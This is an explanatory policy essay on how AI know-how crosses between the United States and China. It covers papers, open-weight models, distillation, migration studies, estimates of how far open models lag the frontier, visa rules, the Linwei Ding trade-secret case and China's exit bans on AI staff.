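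Researchers can be cautious even without a formal ban, however. One Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing post at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that submitting would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Another scientist was undecided, partly because the co-authors worked in different regions and companies and faced different risks. A boycott by one country's researchers can therefore affect papers they write with people elsewhere.

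The conference opens in Sydney on December 6, and a count of its authors will give a first idea of how many researchers stayed away. It may not be many, judging by IJCAI, a long-established international AI conference. The China Computer Federation had already lowered IJCAI's rating, but Chinese researchers still submitted more papers to it in 2026 than anyone else, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Many of them could not attend because they lacked visas. IJCAI is an imperfect comparison, though, because a lower rating is a milder signal than a public call for a boycott.

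In similar earlier disputes, restrictions were loosened after scientists protested. In 2004 the US sanctions office dropped a ruling that would have made journals ask for permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran, and in 2019 the publisher IEEE reversed a ban that affected Huawei researchers. Both cases fit the view that AI research is a shared field whose members want to keep it that way.

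The 2026 dispute may have more lasting effects, because China now has its own AI conferences to build on. Within weeks, CAST and other scientific bodies approached the organizers of these conferences about making them more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese researcher on the NeurIPS organizing committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". If the best Chinese work moves to conferences at home, Americans will still be able to read much of it, but they will have fewer chances to meet the researchers.

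### Work that leaves no joint paper

Co-authorship data cover only collaboration that ends in a publication. They leave out conversations at conferences, advice to former students, and research that builds on another country's models without involving their developers. They also leave out most of the daily contact between people of different origins. Any paper that Chinese-born researchers at Meta write with their American colleagues counts as an American paper.

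Frontier AI research often isn't published. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers in CSET's study, 61 worked in industry, and the leading American companies have since become much more secretive. Their researchers may know more about training a frontier model than anyone who still publishes, but a study of papers can't show whether they exchange ideas with people in China.

This secrecy can also distort the trend. If a professor at MIT who writes two papers a year with a friend in Beijing joins a company that doesn't publish, the annual count of joint papers falls by two, just as it would if either government had ordered them to stop.

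## How AI knowledge crosses borders

Joint papers are only one way AI knowledge moves between countries, and most of the others leave fewer traces. A researcher in Hangzhou can read a paper from California without contacting its authors, download a model and study how it works, or hire someone who used to work at Google. These channels carry different kinds of knowledge, and a government that closes one may leave the rest open.

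| Channel | What it carries | Does anyone have to move? |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and published code | Results and methods | No |
| Open-weight models | A working system | No |
| Training on a rival's outputs | Part of a system's behavior | No |
| Hiring and return migration | Tacit know-how | Yes |
| Diaspora contacts | Advice, news and some know-how | Someone already has |
| Theft | Private documents, code or whole models | Sometimes |

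Even companies that release open-weight models withhold some of their methods. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

Training on a rival's outputs is a form of *distillation*. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. DeepSeek openly distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. Some of these were versions of Meta's Llama, so reasoning methods from a Chinese company were built into an American model.

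A company can also train its own model on a closed model's answers if it can buy access. In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. The answers show what a model does but not how its developer built it. DeepSeek's R1 also prints its intermediate reasoning, which makes it easier to imitate than a model that shows only its conclusions.

Someone who steals a closed model's parameters gets roughly what an open-weight release would have provided. Stolen documents can include unpublished methods, though the thief still lacks the experience of the people who wrote them. Outsiders have no good way to estimate how much AI knowledge crosses borders through theft.

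### What inventors pass on when they move

Economists have studied migration and knowledge mostly through patents, which list the inventors' addresses and the earlier patents they built on. *The Global Race for Talent* (Prato, 2025) uses European patent records to follow inventors who moved between the European Union and the United States. One was Jean Calvignac, a French engineer who moved to North Carolina in 1998 and worked on IBM's network processors. Before moving, he had filed more than 40 patents, mostly with French colleagues. He filed over 30 more in America and worked with more than 100 new people, about half of them in French laboratories.

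Calvignac was unusually prolific, so Prato compared each migrant with similar inventors from the same country who had stayed. After moving, migrants filed 33% more patent applications per year. Inventors whose collaborator had emigrated also filed 16% more per year than inventors with a similar collaborator who stayed.

These comparisons can only account for differences that appear in the patent records. An inventor may get an offer from abroad because a project is about to succeed, in which case both the migrant and the old colleagues would have filed more patents even without the move. The 16% figure also covers only people who had worked directly with the migrant, so it would miss any losses to others in the country.

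Agrawal, Kapur and colleagues (2011), in *Brain drain or brain bank?*, looked at the effect on a whole country. They took 831 patents by inventors in India between 1981 and 2000 and listed the earlier patents these cited. They matched each cited patent with a control, a patent from the same year and technical field that those inventors had not cited. If location and origin made no difference, patents from India or the Indian diaspora would be no more likely than others to be cited patents rather than controls.

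Members of the Indian diaspora were identified by last name, using Indian phone directories. This method is cruder than using birthplace records, but in a telephone survey 97% of people with the listed names said they were of Indian origin.

Real citations made up 49% of patents with no Indian connection, 56% of patents by the diaspora, and 88% or 89% of patents by other inventors in India. So an inventor who left became a much weaker source of knowledge for those who stayed, though still a slightly better one than a foreigner. India also lost someone who could use what others knew. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that even if living in the same country gave no advantage, people at home would have to be more than twice as likely to learn from an emigrant as from a foreigner for emigration to improve India's overall access to knowledge. They were only about 1.13 times as likely.

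Prato's findings and those of Agrawal and colleagues can both be right. An emigrant's close colleagues may gain from staying in contact, while other people at home lose someone they would have met. India in the 1990s also had far fewer inventors than Europe to replace those who left.

Much of the diaspora effect in the Indian data went through multinational companies. Inventors in India were especially likely to cite diaspora members who worked for the same company in another country. Once Agrawal and colleagues controlled for this, the remaining effect could have been due to chance. For AI, this suggests that a laboratory like Microsoft's in Beijing carries more knowledge across borders than shared origin alone, though Microsoft has been pulling back from China.

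Computing was the only field where being in India gave no clear advantage. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that Indian software inventors drew on a more global body of knowledge. That seems likely, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true advantage could be almost as large as the average for all fields. They also found that the diaspora contributed more to India's most cited inventions than to ordinary ones, so an average may understate how much the diaspora contributes to research near the frontier.

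#### From patents to factories

Ties to American science also seem to make other countries more productive. In *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion*, Kerr (2008) used the names on American patents to measure how many researchers of each ethnic origin worked in the United States. When a country's scientific integration with the United States was 10% stronger, its manufacturing output was 1% to 3% higher.

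Causation could run the other way, since a country whose industry is growing may send more students abroad. Kerr therefore also looked at what happened when the United States changed its immigration quotas. These changes affected how many scientists could come, but had little to do with factories in the scientists' home countries.

These studies give good reason to think that Chinese researchers in California pass on some knowledge to people in China, but the effects are probably a different size in AI. Calvignac could file patents with his old colleagues in France because IBM let him. A researcher at a secretive AI company usually can't write anything with a friend in Beijing, and China and the United States are rivals in a way that France and the United States are not. Kerr's result covers all of manufacturing, where a country can gain a lot from ten-year-old technology. A ten-year-old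 AI method would be of little use to a company trying to reach the frontier, unless it was something as basic as ResNet.

### When foreign papers stopped arriving

The First World War provides the best evidence on what happens when scientists lose access to each other's papers. Journals from the other side arrived after long delays, and conferences were canceled or admitted scientists from one side only. After the war, the Allies prolonged the split by boycotting scientists from Germany and its partners. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses papers and references from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, and finds that the share of citations to recent research from the other side fell by about 85%.

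The fall in citations to enemy research seems to reflect a loss of access more than patriotism. Citations to foreign papers from before the war, which scientists could still find in their libraries, did not fall disproportionately. They probably would have if scientists had been reading enemy research but refusing to cite it.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether the loss did any harm by comparing scientists in fields that had relied on the other side's best work with scientists in fields that had relied on their own country's. In the United States, biochemists belonged to the first group and biologists to the second. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Both groups lived in the same country through the same war, so general disruption can't easily explain the difference. The result also held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of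 whom were working on weapons.

The damage came mostly from losing a small number of papers. Scientists who had depended on the most cited 1% of research lost at least twice as much productivity as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. The most productive scientists also lost the most.

Nothing like this has happened to AI papers, which researchers put online for anyone to read. The closest equivalent is a company's decision not to publish. If the ideas that leading companies keep to themselves are comparable to that top 1%, modest secrecy could do a lot of harm to everyone who depends on those ideas.

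However, companies keep secrets from outsiders at home as well as abroad, so their secrecy doesn't divide the world along national lines as the war did. Neither a professor at Stanford nor one at Tsinghua can read OpenAI's unpublished work.

#### Knowledge without computers

Even when knowledge spreads freely, a country may lack the machines to use it. In 1950 a team from Princeton published the first weather forecast by electronic computer. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how fast other countries adopted the method. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swedish meteorologist who had made his career in America, returned to Stockholm and invited his former colleagues to visit. When the United States signaled that it would restrict computer exports, Sweden built its own machine, drawing heavily on the Princeton design. By 1954 Sweden was issuing computer forecasts during a military exercise,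 a year before the American weather services had a regular system.

Japanese researchers knew the method almost as early. A group in Tokyo was publishing on it by 1950, and one member spent two years at Princeton. But Japan's weather agency had no suitable computer until 1959, when it started regular computer forecasts.

The forecasting method spread across borders within a few years through papers, visitors and one famous returnee, and only those with access to computers could use it. AI looks similar in this respect. But the countries Yang described were on friendly terms with the United States, and weather forecasters had little reason to keep secrets from one another.

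### How far behind are Chinese models?

If knowledge crosses borders quickly, the best Chinese models should stay close to the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, the company Yang Zhilin founded after returning to Beijing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

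The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4. It grew to 93 days because no better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days.

Raschka's method compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons mostly coincide, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot was already selling access to the model on October 23. Counted from that day, the Chinese company's lag was 52 days. On another index from the same testing firm, the model scored 55, above Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

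Other estimates put open models further behind. Epoch AI calculates an average lag for 2026 from its own general index, and Mozilla bases its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

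| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

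The lag is about twice as long on private tests, probably because developers can tune their models, intentionally or not, to questions they have seen. Private tests are therefore probably a better guide to how models do on unfamiliar work. All of these estimates of the lag may also be too low because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

It is hard to say whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's average has risen from three months to four, a small change for such a rough measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart, puts the widest gap, of nearly ten months, in December 2024, when DeepSeek released its V3 model. The LessWrong post puts the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The two sources use different tests, but a single release can also change the result a great deal, so a claim that China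 is catching up or falling behind may mostly reflect who released a model most recently.

A lag of several months doesn't keep a dangerous ability in one country for long. The best open-weight model in Barry's comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test, it broke into six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by analyzing security fixes that had not yet reached users.

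### Models and methods that went both ways

Open-weight models first spread mainly from the United States. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. Chinese developers built on the Llama family, and Meta later studied the work of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The larger movement now seems to be in the other direction. By March 2026, developers had posted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, according to Luong. No other model family had as many. Many of them are probably compressed copies or small adjustments, so the number is better evidence of Qwen's popularity than of new research.

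American companies also use these models in their products. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Price is one reason. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Luong reports, and scored the same on a general index.

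American companies' use of Kimi, a Chinese model, is a knowledge spillover from China to the United States. But a company that uses Kimi to answer customers' questions learns almost nothing about how to train such a model. Cross-border use is therefore better evidence of the spread of working systems than of the spread of know-how.

Methods have also crossed borders in both directions. Kaiming He's team developed residual connections in Beijing, and Google researchers used them in the Transformer, which they introduced in 2017. Chinese companies now build their language models on that architecture.

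*Mixture of experts* has a similar history. These models contain many smaller networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text, which saves computation. Google researchers applied the idea to large language models in 2017. According to Luong, DeepSeek later popularized it in open models near the frontier, along with *chain-of-thought reasoning*, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Leading companies in both countries now use these methods.

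Luong may give DeepSeek too much credit for this. Google had already used a mixture of experts in its Gemini 1.5 model in early 2024, and OpenAI had released a reasoning model months before R1. American companies would probably have adopted both methods without DeepSeek. DeepSeek added a detailed public account of how to make them work cheaply, which companies in either country could use.

### A simple model of spillovers

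The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published a model in 1988 that helps to show how spillovers affect a lead. They considered two competing companies, each of which benefits from its own research and from a fixed fraction of its rival's. The same idea works for two countries. Let *x* be a country's research effort and *b* the fraction of the other country's effort that it also benefits from:

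*American knowledge = x(US) + b · x(China)*

*Chinese knowledge = x(China) + b · x(US)*

Subtracting one from the other gives the American lead:

*lead = (1 − b) · (x(US) − x(China))*

Suppose the United States puts in an effort of 10 and China an effort of 6. These invented numbers illustrate how the lead depends on *b*.

| *b* | American knowledge | Chinese knowledge | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
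| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 1 |

As *b* rises, both countries know more, but the American lead shrinks. Whether spillovers are good for the United States therefore depends on what its government wants. It should prefer the bottom row if it wants better medicine and faster growth, but the top row if it wants to stay as far ahead of China as possible, even though Americans then know less.

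In Prato's model, which was fitted to patent data, stopping inventors from moving between Europe and America lowered the long-run growth rate on both sides by 6%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Doubling the number of European inventors who could enter the United States raised the growth rate on both sides by 4%, although Europe then produced fewer innovations. These results depend partly on an assumption that new technology eventually reaches the country that is behind even if nobody moves.

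#### What the model leaves out

The model uses the same *b* in both directions, although Chinese companies publish more about their best models than American companies do. Suppose the United States benefits from three quarters of China's research, and China from one quarter of America's. American knowledge is then 14.5 and Chinese knowledge 8.5, so the lead is 6, which is larger than it would be with no spillovers. A leading country can therefore gain from its rival's openness if it keeps its own research secret.

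Chinese companies still have reasons to publish, such as winning users abroad. Luong also argues that China's factories will produce data on robots and manufacturing that American companies can't easily get. If so, *b* may be low in both directions for some kinds of knowledge.

Effort is fixed in the model, but a country that gets its rival's results for free may do less research of its own. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin found that when *b* is above one half, two companies that set their research budgets together do more research than two that decide separately. Effort would also change if one country chose to slow down.

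The model also leaves out time, counting a result that takes two years to cross the Pacific the same as one that takes a week, even though a lead in AI consists mostly of that delay. It further assumes that each country discovers different things. If Chinese researchers mostly find what Americans already know, the United States gains less from spillovers than the table suggests.

Countries need computing capacity as well as knowledge to train large AI models, so China could learn everything about how an American company trained a model and still be unable to train one as large. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. By Luong's figures, the American company xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

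### Do closed laboratories keep the ideas that matter?

Some people would say that this account is out of date. In 2015 a team at Microsoft could publish its best idea within weeks. Luong notes that the leading American companies now have strong reasons to treat their training methods and data as trade secrets. On this view *b* has fallen, published papers contain mostly second-rate ideas, and important knowledge leaves a company only through departing employees. Migration would then be the main remaining channel, and governments would have more reason to control it.

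Some of the evidence on model gaps fits this view. Chinese models are further behind on private tests and in cybersecurity than on well-known public tests, as one would expect if their developers had copied what was visible and missed some of the rest. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

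AI know-how seems to spread across borders even without researchers moving. Few Chinese researchers at American institutions go home each year, and companies have become more secretive, yet estimates still put Chinese AI months behind American AI. DeepSeek quickly matched OpenAI's o1, which suggests that competitors can often work backwards from what a model does, even when its maker keeps the methods secret.

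A small gap doesn't prove that *b* is high, however. In the model, the United States leads by 1 if the efforts are 10 and 6 and *b* is 0.75, but also if the efforts are 10 and 9 and *b* is zero. In the second case, Chinese companies have kept up by making the same discoveries on their own, which is quite possible given how many strong researchers China now has. Test scores would be the same in both cases, but a policy of closing every channel would raise the American lead from 1 to 4 in the first case and do nothing in the second.

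Amazon's record is weak evidence against the idea that know-how travels mainly with people. Amazon can hire from OpenAI or Anthropic without anyone leaving the country, and it can buy as many advanced chips as it can afford. But its Ergo model, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The evidence is weak because Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi. Still, being an American company evidently hasn't given Amazon Anthropic's know-how.

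Hiring probably spreads know-how between American companies. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10% of companies that hired the most received 73% of the workers who moved in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. But on average, more than a quarter of the American companies at the center of the network left that central group each year, compared with under a tenth for other kinds of work.

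Li and colleagues counted only moves within each region, so their data can't show how much know-how goes to China. They also observed job changes but not what people taught their new colleagues. But if companies learn each other's secrets mainly by hiring, and mostly hire people who already live nearby, secrecy makes know-how more local than published research was. Local moves are easier because an engineer can change employers within San Francisco without getting a visa or finding a new school for the children.

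Migration is most plausibly the main remaining channel for the tacit knowledge needed to train the largest models. This is much less plausible for AI knowledge in general, because papers, open-weight models and the outputs of closed models all cross borders without anyone moving. Even for tacit knowledge, the number of people who move may be a poor guide to how much they carry. The biochemists of 1914 suffered mainly from losing access to a tiny share of the world's papers, and a few engineers who have run the largest training projects might similarly be more useful to a Chinese company than hundreds of ordinary returnees. Comparing Chinese companies' models before and after they hired such engineers could test this, but the companies that have the data have strong reasons to keep it secret.

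## Visas, investigations and exit bans

If a few experienced engineers have the most important know-how, a government that wants to keep AI progress at home might try to control where they go. The United States has mostly used visas and criminal investigations. China pays researchers to come and has recently stopped some of its own from leaving.

### American limits on foreign researchers

In May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043. It bars Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ties to an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Having studied or worked at such an institution is enough, whatever the person worked on. CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start graduate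 degrees in science and engineering in the United States each year. The proclamation has no end date, and Joe Biden left it in place. KrASIA reports that Trump's second administration has also begun revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to China's government.

The China Initiative was a Justice Department program that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to prosecute economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned professors who had failed to disclose a Chinese job or grant. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first of them to go on trial. After the jury failed to agree, a judge acquitted him of fraud, finding that he had been caught up in confusing rules and had not intended to deceive anyone, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021). The department ended the program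 after an internal review, partly because it had created an impression of bias against people with family ties to China. Prosecutors can still bring the same charges under the same laws.

The H-1B is the main American visa for foreigners in skilled jobs. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. In September 2025 Trump raised the fee for a new H-1B to $100,000. A federal judge struck down the increase in June 2026 because Congress hadn't approved it (Wiseman, *What to know about Trump's $100,000 fee on H-1B visas*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to revive the fee (PTI, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026), and the government is not enforcing it.

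A month later, the administration tried a different approach with the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), which proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit. The department describes the fee as helping to pay for the immigration system, presumably to make it easier to defend in court than the last one. The department accepted comments until September 24, and the fee has no legal force unless it issues a final rule.

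The proposal would affect AI researchers unevenly. It exempts universities, according to Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026), so it would not affect someone hired as a professor. An H-1B usually lasts three years at first, which makes the fee about $34,000 a year. A company that pays a leading researcher a million dollars could easily absorb that, but a startup might give up on hiring a new graduate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects demand to fall so sharply that some of the 85,000 visas could go unused, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). The fee isn't aimed at China. Indians receive about seven in ten H-1B approvals and Chinese citizens about one in eight.

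### Do restrictions send researchers to China?

Critics say these measures backfire. A researcher whom the United States turns away or frightens off keeps doing research, so China may keep or regain someone it would otherwise have lost. The argument holds only if the restrictions make people leave or stay away, many of those people end up in China, and their work there brings Chinese AI closer to the frontier.

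#### Who leaves and who stays away

The best-known study of departures is *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and four colleagues. They used the addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers to find scientists of Chinese origin who had worked in the United States and then moved abroad. Departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began. They also surveyed 1,304 professors of Chinese origin at American universities, of whom 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving.

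The timing fits the critics' account, but the pandemic began little more than a year after the China Initiative, and Chinese universities were hiring heavily. Both may have contributed to the departures. The scholars' group that ran the survey campaigned on the issue, and worried professors had more reason to answer, so the survey probably overstates the fear. Many more researchers also consider leaving than actually do.

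If departures were rare to begin with, the 75% rise is compatible with the follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang, in which only ten of 100 Chinese AI researchers had moved to China after six years. When 1% of a group leaves each year, about six in 100 will have left after six years, compared with about ten if the yearly rate is 75% higher. A sample of 100 people is too small to tell the two rates apart.

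Students seem to have reacted earlier than professors. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, used CVs to compare how the choices of ethnically Chinese students and other students changed between 2016 and 2019. The ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend a doctoral program in the United States, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay after graduating.

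This design deals better with general trends, because anything that affected all students equally drops out of the comparison. The period also ends before the pandemic, but it ends before the 2020 proclamation too, so the study measures the effect of growing tension between the two governments and can't isolate any one policy.

#### Where they go

In Xie's data, about two thirds of the scientists who left went to China, but Flynn and colleagues found that students became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries. Both findings can be true because a professor with a reputation can get a well-funded laboratory in Shanghai, while a 22-year-old who wants a foreign doctorate can go to Toronto or London.

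These studies contain little evidence about students who never apply abroad, and there may be many of them. Ma and Yang of the Carnegie Endowment give tighter visa rules as one of two causes of China's higher retention rate. The rules apply especially to Chinese graduate students in science, as Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

#### What they do there

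Some returnees do frontier work. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot is the most obvious example, and Yao Shunyu, a prominent OpenAI researcher, left to become chief AI scientist at Tencent, according to KrASIA. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told the same outlet, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." The student had also thought about Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, but had heard a rumor that staff there couldn't use the same cloud services as in America. The student reasoned that if this was true, it made more sense to go straight to a Chinese company.

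Thousand Talents, a Chinese program that began in 2008, offered scientists abroad money and laboratories to move to China. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied recruits to its branch for younger scientists. They found that the recruits were strong researchers but as a group fell short of the very best. After moving, the recruits published more than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. The study covers many fields besides AI, but it suggests that someone who moves to China may well achieve more there than in a crowded American department.

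Each step of the backfire argument has some support, but the evidence for different steps comes from different groups of people. Nobody has tracked AI researchers who moved to Chinese laboratories after an American restriction and shown that the restriction caused the move. Yao, for example, might have gone to Tencent under any visa policy.

### Linwei Ding and the security argument

Defenders of restrictions can accept every figure above and still argue that a single engineer with the right access could take what a company spent billions to develop, even if most Chinese researchers are not disloyal. Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and officials can pressure relatives, so a researcher's good intentions may not be enough. Convictions show only the minimum amount of theft, since a successful thief may never appear in court. People who go home lawfully also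 take experience with them that no contract covers.

The clearest proven theft from an AI company is Linwei Ding's. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and setting up another. He promised potential investors an AI supercomputer based on an altered copy of Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

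A San Francisco jury took three hours to convict a former Google worker in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI said this was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

In August, less than seven months after the verdict, trial judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven economic espionage counts against Ding and let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Ding had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai and written that he would help China reach the international level in computing power. According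 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria took this as evidence that Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government" and saw no sign that he meant to give officials the secrets.

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

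The case shows that an employee of a leading AI company can copy a great deal and go unnoticed for a year or more. It is weaker evidence for visa restrictions. Ding began copying three years after Google hired him, when a Chinese company was trying to recruit him, so an official examining his visa application in 2019 could hardly have detected a plan he probably didn't have yet. Google was in a much better position to notice the uploads. US citizenship doesn't rule out theft either. Chenguang Gong, whom a Los Angeles judge sentenced to 46 months for stealing missile-detection secrets, was a citizen of both the United States and China, according to the Department of Justice.

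The files were also mostly about hardware and infrastructure. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone in China built anything with them, and it is hard to know how much the files would have helped a small company without Google's engineers or budget.

#### Weighing theft against contribution

Matt Sheehan, who ran the follow-up study, told KrASIA that nobody can know what share of Chinese researchers are spies. But he finds it very difficult to imagine that losses from spying could match the contribution of Chinese researchers, which he puts at a quarter to a third of American AI research.

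That is a good answer for someone who wants the United States to know as much as possible, but less complete for someone who wants the largest possible lead, since a few secrets could matter more to a rival than thousands of ordinary papers do to the country that produced them.

The spillover model from the previous section gives a rough way to compare the two. With research efforts of 10 for the United States and 6 for China, and each country benefiting from half of the other's work, the American lead is 2. Suppose a restriction reduces American effort by one unit because researchers leave for Canada, which is outside the model. To keep the lead at 2, the restriction also has to reduce the share of American work that reaches China from 50% to 44%. If the researchers go to China instead, the share has to fall to 39%, a cut almost twice as large.

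The numbers are invented, but they show why the destination matters so much to the backfire argument. They also show the difficulty facing restrictions on people. Much of what reaches China comes through papers, open-weight models and the outputs of closed models, which a visa rule doesn't affect, so even six percentage points might be more than it could achieve. A rule aimed at the few people with access to the most valuable secrets would be more likely to succeed than one that covers every graduate of certain universities.

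### China recruits, and shuts the exit

China now recruits foreign scientists as well as Chinese scientists abroad. Over the past two years it has offered large research grants and introduced a visa for scientists, The Straits Times reports. The K visa, which opened in October 2025, is for young people in science and technology and doesn't require an invitation from an employer. So far there is little sign of a rush. Few foreign researchers speak Chinese, and hardly any of the leading researchers with American undergraduate degrees work in China.

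In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had restricted foreign travel by top AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) attributes the restrictions to fear that Western companies were poaching these staff. The government has not published a list of the people affected, so outsiders don't know whether there are dozens or thousands. It is also unclear whether they need permission for each trip or can't go abroad at all.

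China's new exit and entry rules took effect on September 15. They allow the authorities to stop citizens who violate export controls or threaten "technological security" from leaving the country, according to Reuters' *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026). AsiaOne's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) links the rules partly to official worry about technology exports as international competition grows.

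Chinese officials deny that this is a general restriction on travel. In *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times reports the immigration agency's denial and accuses Western media of misrepresenting the rules. The rules concern people suspected of breaking the law and will never affect most Chinese travelers. AI engineers have more reason to worry, because it isn't obvious when know-how in someone's head becomes a technology export, and they might find out only at the airport that theirs has.

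#### The founders of Manus

Manus, a Beijing startup, became known in 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. That July it moved its office to Singapore. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company and that Manus would close its operations in China, according to Fortune (2026). The price was $2 billion.

Chinese authorities soon said they would review the sale, on the grounds that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Both were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026),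 which relays a report in the *Financial Times*. They could still travel within China. Meta maintained that the deal was legal.

The commission prohibited the acquisition on April 27 in a one-line statement, the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports. In August Manus announced that it would become independent again, which China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls a rare unwinding of a large cross-border technology deal. By September the founders were running the company again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

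Manus was based in Singapore and about to come under American ownership, but Beijing treated it as Chinese because of its origin and successfully enforced that position. Many Chinese founders had moved their companies to Singapore to distance them from China, a strategy that now looks much less safe.

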